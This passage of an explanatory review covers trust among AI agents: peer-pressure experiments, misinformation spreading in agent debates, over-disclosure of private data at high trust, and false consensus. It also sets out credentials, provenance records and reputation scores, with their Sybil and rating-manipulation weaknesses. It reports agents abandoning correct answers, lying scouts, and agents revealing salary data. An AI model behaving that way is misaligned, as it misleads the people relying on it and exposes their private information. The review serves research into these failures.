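2. The model reads an invented record of earlier quiz rounds, in which its peers gave the same answers as it did 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time.
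3. The model sees the peers' answers to the current question and answers again.

The researchers define a peer's "trust level" as how often it agreed with the model in the past, which may differ from how often it was right. A peer that shares all the model's mistakes would get the highest level.

On the current question, each peer either repeats the model's first answer or gives one of two alternatives. If the model was right, the alternatives are the most and least plausible wrong options. If it was wrong, they are the right answer and another plausible wrong option. The table shows how past agreement affected Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models tested.

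| Outcome | Peer had never agreed before | Peer had always agreed before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept a right answer when the peer gave the most plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Kept a right answer when the peer gave the least plausible wrong one | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the peer gave the right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

When other agents had a history of agreeing with Qwen, it was about 5 points more likely to accept a correction from them, but 22 points more likely to abandon a right answer for an implausible one. Pescetelli and Yeung's research suggests that people who get no feedback have a similar tendency to follow those who have agreed with them, but Qwen did so even when it had considered their answers very unlikely.

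Song and colleagues call the share of right answers that a model keeps its resistance, R, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects its utility, U. If a model working alone is right on a fraction p of questions, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × U − p × (1 − R)

The more accurate a model is on its own, the more it can lose from the influence of other agents. For example, a model that gets 65 of 100 questions right alone and then abandons 26% of those answers loses about 17 correct answers. It has only 35 wrong answers to correct, so it must correct 48% of them to break even.

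The models mostly lost accuracy, but the design made this likely, because each peer had only a one in three chance of giving the right answer, whether or not the model's first answer was right. Most models would do better to ignore such peers, but a lead agent would not do better to ignore competent sub-agents. The effect of past agreement is more informative than the overall loss because it shows that the models used a poor guide to reliability.

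Training improved accuracy more than judgement. Song and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns a reward for each right answer. After supervised fine-tuning, models averaged 44.2% accuracy with peers present. The share of right answers they kept was 16 percentage points lower than before training, and the share of wrong answers they corrected was 7 points higher. With the best version of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, so the models still lost about 7% of their solo accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about whether that loss is larger than before training. The abstract says robustness fell, but the results describe it as comparable.

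The five models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and they interacted with scripted peers, so the numbers may not apply to the much stronger models that developers now use as agents.

### False claims among well-meaning agents

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied real models talking to each other, whereas in KAIROS the researchers wrote the peers' answers. Three copies of a model debated questions about everyday reasoning, facts or morality. One, two or all three had read a passage with a false claim that pointed to a wrong answer. None had been told to deceive, like a sub-agent that has found a page with false information.

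Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually changed it by at most 6 points. The debates used only passages that two other models had classified as misleading, so their results apply to particularly effective misinformation.

In a three-agent debate, two agents can outvote a misinformed third, which researchers may mistake for evidence that debate protects against misinformation. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a vote among three agents that never communicated, the same number of which had read the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was better by up to 24 points, though for one of the three models tested it was better on only some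 of the tasks.

When other agents disagreed with the misinformed agent, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of a dissenting agent that had not read the passage. But the misinformed agent disagreed with others much more often, so it had more chances to change their answers. Other agents also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last in each round (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0 to 17%). If lead agents behave similarly, the order in which a lead agent reads its sub-agents' summaries could affect what it tells the user.

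A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents voted, and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy.

Agents can also fail by giving too little weight to the one member of a group who knows something important. Anthropic tested both kinds of failure. In one experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had told the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to find out. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

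In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had trouble either sharing the facts or believing them.

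Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more sceptical would fix the first problem and worsen the second. That danger is real, although the simple warning in the debates shows that some extra scepticism can be added with little harm. It would be better to teach agents to tell a liar from a colleague who knows something new, which is difficult because both contradict the rest of the group.

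### Trust and the disclosure of private information

An agent that trusts another may reveal too much to it, as well as believe it too readily. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 conversations between an agent that held sensitive information and an agent that needed some of it for a task. In one scenario, a project manager's agent asks for a team's total salary cost. The other agent should give the total but not anyone's name or pay.

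The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They measured the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the task required, which they call the over-exposure rate. The table shows this rate for four models on AgentScope, a software framework for running several agents together.

| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Default trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
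| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Disclosure rose with trust for every model, but part of this increase was built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. An agent told to refuse less and explain more will disclose more even if trust itself has no effect. The results show how sharply each model responds to such a setting, but not that agents which come to trust each other through experience would become equally careless.

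The framework also made a large difference. At low trust, DeepSeek revealed too much in 12% of conversations on AgentScope but in 38% on another framework, AutoGen. A company that switched from AgentScope to AutoGen could therefore triple how often its agents reveal too much, without changing the model or the trust setting.

Xu and colleagues also report that higher trust made agents more successful at their tasks. The evidence is doubtful because the success rates they quote for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite shows over-exposure. Agents may plausibly finish more tasks when they share information freely, but showing this would require a separate measure of success. Both safeguards they tested, splitting up the sensitive information and adding a guardian agent, reduced disclosure at high trust by 20 to 49%.

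Further evidence suggests that groups of agents can get more done while behaving worse. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in two practical settings. They found that a team of models trained to behave ethically does not necessarily behave as ethically as one such model alone. Testing each agent alone is therefore not enough to establish how the team will behave.

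### When agents cite agents

All these experiments end after a few rounds, but what agents write can stay on the web for years. Marchal and colleagues describe what could happen as agents increasingly learn from pages that other agents wrote. In their example, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment reads a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse. It presents the story as news, and other AI systems read and repeat its report. Agents that trade shares could even make a false prediction look true by acting on it.

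The same thing could happen to the knee agent. Suppose a clinic's blog claims that 80% of its patients improved. One agent cites the blog in an article, a second cites the article, and a third summarises both. The knee agent now finds four pages that agree. If the other three pages only repeat the blog, the errors of all four have a correlation of 1, and the pages are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 1) = 1 independent source. Checking each link against its page wouldn't reveal that the claims all come from the blog.

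Marchal and colleagues add that agents might deliberately produce content that seems to come from several independent sources. They also expect that knowledge could become more uniform, and less common views harder to find, if most people use agents with similar training data and goals. They fear longer-term "epistemic drift", in which shared knowledge gradually moves away from human standards of evidence.

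These are predictions, but researchers have observed some parts of the loop. Models share errors, agents adopt false claims from each other, and Zhang and colleagues found that research agents read pages that anyone can edit. AI also already writes some of the news that agents read. These findings don't show how often a false claim completes the loop, or how often someone corrects it on the way. In the debates run by Becker and colleagues, the agents converged over several rounds and did not drift towards the wrong answer.

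*From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a definition of false consensus that could help researchers measure it. A group reaches false consensus when its members' adoption of a false claim stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. This excludes errors that spread only briefly. But applying the definition requires knowing that the claim is false, which is easy in an experiment but often impossible on the web.

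Drift is harder still to measure, because the reference works used to check for it may also have drifted. Researchers could take a fixed sample of claims every year, trace each supporting page back to its origin, and count how many separate origins remain. A falling count would be a warning even if nobody yet knew which claims were wrong.

### The person at the end of the chain

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that shared errors are especially hard for a human supervisor to notice, because several agents have checked the work and all agree, so the system seems to be working as intended. This claim is an argument, not an experimental result, but the 29 unanimous wrong answers in Kohli's study are examples of what it describes.

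Some evidence suggests that groups of artificial agents influence people. The review by Everett and colleagues describes people who shifted their moral judgements to match a group of AI avatars in virtual reality. This doesn't show how much more several agreeing agents influence people than one does. Several agents may also be more persuasive because they make more claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims is closely related to influence. A fair test would give everyone the same arguments, divided among one, three or five agents, and tell some participants that all the agents use the same model.

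We can judge the results against the earlier example, in which five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A person who sees all five agree should be about 85% confident in their answer, but would be 99.9% confident if they treated the agents' errors as independent. The difference between the person's confidence and 85% would measure how far the agreement had misled them.

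Readers of the knee report have a harder task than participants in such an experiment, because they never see the sub-agents. They may read only that "several sources agree", without learning that one model chose all the sources or that they all repeat one blog.

People can have good reason to believe the work of even a very large team of agents if each step is checked by something other than another agent's opinion. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents had to prove 60 statements, including the theorem itself, starting from definitions and 47 results proved in earlier work. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

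If each of 60 steps had a 95% chance of being right and nobody checked them, all 60 would be right only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). The team avoided this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A grader checked each proof that an agent submitted, so agents could use each other's results without having to trust whoever had proved them. Even if a thousand copies of the same model made the same mistake in a proof, Lean would reject it.

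The agents still had to rely on each other's notes and on the lead's division of the work. Lean can't check those, and in an earlier project the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. But a false note could only waste time, not make a false theorem pass. To know whether the theorem is proved, a person has to trust the checker and confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, which is far less work than reading the proof.

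No program can check in this way whether a summary of a knee trial is faithful or whether the trial was sound. If five sub-agents agree that the injections work, someone still has to read the trials and count how many separate ones the sub-agents relied on.

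## Credentials, provenance records and reputation scores as grounds for trust

An agent that can't fully check a summary from a stranger has to rely partly on what it can find out about the stranger. Suppose the lead agent in the knee example hires an outside agent that specialises in medical trials and belongs to an unfamiliar company. The outside agent may have a credential, which shows who issued or owns the agent. Its summary may come with a provenance record, which shows where the content came from and who changed it. The outside agent may also have a reputation score, which summarises its past conduct, but none of the three proves that the summary is true.

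### What credentials and provenance records prove

A credential is a digitally signed statement. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Marchal and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that list their owner or developer, the model version they run on, and the model's main training data. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would add the tasks the agent may perform and evidence of its past behaviour.

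Credentials protect well against false claims of identity. A web page that invents surgeons to sway a language model can't forge a medical board's signature on their credentials. However, Hu and Rong (2025) point out in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that a credential depends on a careful issuer and can remain valid after the agent's behaviour worsens.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an agent's permission to use a system should be revocable at any moment. In the institute's 2026 *Q&A* on AI agents, its researcher Jennifer Tang says that revoking permission in this way requires knowing what normal behaviour looks like and keeping good logs, which smaller companies may be unable to do. Ordinary software should also carry out security checks. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites earlier work on the limits of relying on a language model alone for security procedures, and the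 experiments on persuasion suggest that one reason for these limits is that a well-written message might persuade the model to skip a check.

A provenance record is a chain of signed entries, one for each person or agent that created or changed the content. Such records could have helped the knee agent, which read the clinic blog's claim that 80% of patients improved on four different pages. If each page had recorded where it got the figure, the agent would have seen that all four relied on one source. But every writer along the way would have to keep the record, and it would only trace the figure to the clinic, not show whether the patients had improved.

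Marchal and colleagues note that current tools, such as Google's SynthID watermark, mainly show whether AI generated content. That is a poor guide to truth, since people can mislead with a genuine photograph taken out of context and can use AI for harmless edits.

### One exchange, step by step

Marchal and colleagues sketch how two agents could exchange information in a way that others can check. In the knee example, it might go like this:

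1. The lead agent asks the trial agent for the results of all randomised trials of the injections.
2. Each agent presents its credentials to the other.
3. The lead agent states its purpose, which is to advise a patient.
4. The trial agent sends the results with its signature.
5. It adds a summary of its method, listing its sources and how much weight it gave each one.
6. A log that nobody can alter afterwards records both messages.
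7. If another trustworthy agent gives a conflicting answer, a third "verifier" agent reads both logs and decides between them. Its reasoning also goes into the log.

The fifth step is the weakest because the trial agent is describing its own work. It could list a trial that it never opened, and its signature would prove only that it had sent the list. A log of the pages it fetched would be better evidence. If the verifier runs on the same model as one of the other agents, it may share that agent's mistakes and rule in its favour.

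Parts of this exchange already exist. Hu and Rong compared three protocols, or shared rules for how agents deal with each other. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, covers purchases. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

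| Part of the exchange | What exists | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | A2A agents publish a card describing their identity and skills, and connect using security certificates | Whether the agent has the skills on its card |
| Purpose and authority | AP2 uses a signed "mandate" that records what the user has authorised | Anything other than payments |
| Signed answer | Ordinary digital signatures | Whether the answer is true |
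| Sources and weights | Not a requirement of any of the three, as Hu and Rong describe them | How the agent reached its answer |
| Log | AP2 leaves an auditable record, while A2A leaves logging to whoever runs the agents | A common log for all kinds of exchange |
| Third-party check | ERC-8004 provides for a registry of independent checks | Whether anyone will use it |

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes one protocol with layers for identity, discovery, negotiating trust and accountability. The missing fourth part matters most for research agents, because a user either authorized a payment or didn't, but whether a summary is fair depends on which trials the agent included and how it weighed them.

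### How reputation scores work

Computer scientists began to treat trust as a number well before language models. Hu and Rong trace the idea to a 1994 framework by Stephen Marsh, in which an agent holds a level of trust in another agent and updates it with experience. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) describes one agent's trust in another as a prediction that the other will produce a good outcome.

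Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a simple formula for such a prediction. If an agent has had r good outcomes and s bad ones, then

reputation = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is like starting every agent with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer scores 1/2, or 0.5. An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, a little below its actual success rate of 0.8, because ten outcomes are a small sample. As the record grows, the imaginary outcomes matter less.

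An agent with two good outcomes and no bad ones also scores 3/4 = 0.75, although its record is much weaker evidence. The formula gives the average of a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible success rate is. Its standard deviation is 0.12 for the agent with ten outcomes and 0.19 for the agent with two, so a user who sees only the score can't tell which agent's success rate is more uncertain.

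Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, address this in Cairn, a service where AI agents can look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them, and rate them afterwards. Cairn pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5:

confidence = n / (n + 3)

published score = confidence × beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

Here n is the total weight of the ratings. The agent with ten outcomes now scores 0.69, and the one with two outcomes scores 0.60. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so the first agent would drop to 0.63 after three days without new ratings.

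Both formulas can count every rater equally. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) describe in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gives more weight to the opinions of trusted members. It assigns each computer in a file-sharing network a single score:

score of i = sum over all j of (score of j × share of j's trust that goes to i)

Each score depends on the others, so the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. In simulations, this reduced the number of fake files downloaded.

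### How the scores fail

An agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones has a beta score of 3/12 = 0.25. If it registers under a new name, its score resets to 0.5. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) shows that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation when new identities are easy to create, if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members, but honest newcomers are then treated poorly too.

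The same agent could instead keep its name and create 30 fake customers who each report a good outcome, which would raise its score to 33/42 = 0.79. Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. Fake customers can also ruin a competitor's reputation. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that gave everyone else the lowest rating did almost no harm while they were a minority. As they approached half of the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all honest agents.

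Success on easy tasks can hide failure on hard ones. Suppose an agent has converted currencies correctly all 95 times and has summarised five medical trials, one well and four badly. If scores are calculated as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), its overall score is 97/102 = 0.95, but its score for trials alone is 2/7 = 0.29. Separate scores for each kind of task would reveal this, though each would be based on fewer outcomes.

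Some people build up a good record to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller can't earn trust for a large sale by making many small ones. Colluders could still invent large sales unless someone checked that the money had changed hands.

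Reputation scores are a further problem for AI agents, unlike eBay sellers, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent's name overnight. Suppose an agent with 98 good outcomes and two bad ones, for a score of 99/102 = 0.97, switches to a cheaper model that is right only half the time. After 20 more jobs, ten of them good, its score is still 109/122 = 0.89.

Jøsang and Ismail reduce the influence of older outcomes by multiplying their weights by a factor between 0 and 1 each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the score after those 20 jobs would be about 0.55. But the weights could then never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect agent could not score above 11/12, or about 0.92. Hu and Rong suggest a period of probation after every major update. A credential that includes the model's version would help users see which part of the record still applies.

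Chard and colleagues also simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The system caught 95% of them during the simulation. But once other agents stopped using a flagged agent, its bad ratings lost their weight, and its score drifted back towards neutral until another agent used it again and got a wrong answer.

Strict caution made lying agents harder to identify. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly. When they used only partners with a good score and enough evidence behind it, detection fell to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means catching every liar and accusing nobody else. Agents had stopped using the suspects, so they gathered no new evidence against them. The cautious agents may have been perfectly safe, but their ratings did little to help anyone else who was considering one of the liars.

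An agent's popularity is a poor substitute for a record of good work. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with the agents' "karma", the site's measure of standing. A second model largely agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.85), although the two models may share the same misjudgements.

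### Evidence from a deployed registry

The ERC-8004 registries let anyone register an agent and rate others. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
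| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

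Most registered agents are placeholders, and most ratings could have come from people who had never used the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of money. Shared funding makes these reviewers suspect but doesn't prove they are fake, because a company could fund many honest accounts. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

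The registry's built-in summary is also easy to manipulate because it is a plain average and ratings can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but a typical agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Even honest ratings don't always measure the same thing. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5, some used 0 to 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

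ERC-8004 warns that fake reviewers can distort the plain average of ratings, and does not present that average as a measure of trust. It relies on users or outside services to select reviewers they trust. Some platforms calculate their own scores, but the wider system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet. A research agent that relied on the plain average would be trusting a score that anyone could change by spending a few cents on ratings.

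Xiong and colleagues recommend using median ratings, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring every rating to point to a real payment or task. These changes would make ratings harder to manipulate, but even an honest rating could be wrong. A customer can pay for a summary of knee trials, find it clear and helpful, and never learn that it left out the largest trial.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

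Hu and Rong compare reputation with five other grounds for trust: credentials, an agent's unverified claims about itself, proof that a computation ran correctly, a deposit the agent forfeits if it misbehaves, and technical limits on what the agent can do. They conclude that none is enough alone, and that agents should demand stronger evidence as the possible harm increases. A simple search might need only a self-description, while a large payment might need proof, a deposit and a human's approval.

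This is sensible advice, though it comes from comparing designs and not from an experiment. It also suits payments better than medical summaries. A program can prove that an agent ran a particular calculation, but not that it chose the right trials. A deposit deters bad work only if someone can show that the work was bad, which could take years with knee injections. Technical limits can stop an agent from emptying a bank account, but not from writing a misleading summary, which is ordinary text sent through a permitted channel. The lead agent may do better to open a few of the trials itself, if the answer could change its advice enough to justify the effort.

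### The privacy objection

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute about the knee report would also record who asked about which illness, when and why. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that tracking identities and authorship in this way could enable surveillance. The danger is greater for someone asking about HIV or an abortion, and their questions could not be erased from a log that nobody can alter.

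One way to protect privacy is to keep messages out of the permanent log. ERC-8004 stores longer documents elsewhere and puts only a link and a hash on the blockchain. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The owner could later delete a medical question, and an auditor who still had a copy could use the hash to check that it was genuine. But if the question was short and predictable, someone could discover it by hashing likely questions and looking for a match, unless the system had added random text before hashing it.

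Agents can also reveal less in the first place. Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms for low-risk tasks. For high-risk tasks, they would require either a link to a legal identity or a pseudonym that still allows redress. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The knee agent might prove that it acts for an adult patient without revealing who the patient is. Such proofs take extra computing time, and someone still has to vouch for the patient's age.

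Using pseudonyms to protect privacy conflicts with building a reputation. If an agent keeps one name, others can judge it by its record, but that record also shows what its user has been doing. Changing the name every day protects the user, but a dishonest agent could do the same to leave a bad record behind.

The conflict is less severe if agents that ask and agents that answer follow different rules. An agent that sells medical summaries needs a lasting name so that others can judge its record. A patient's agent only asks questions, so it could use a new name each time. But to warn others credibly about a bad summary, it has to show that it is a real customer, which means giving up some of the patient's privacy.
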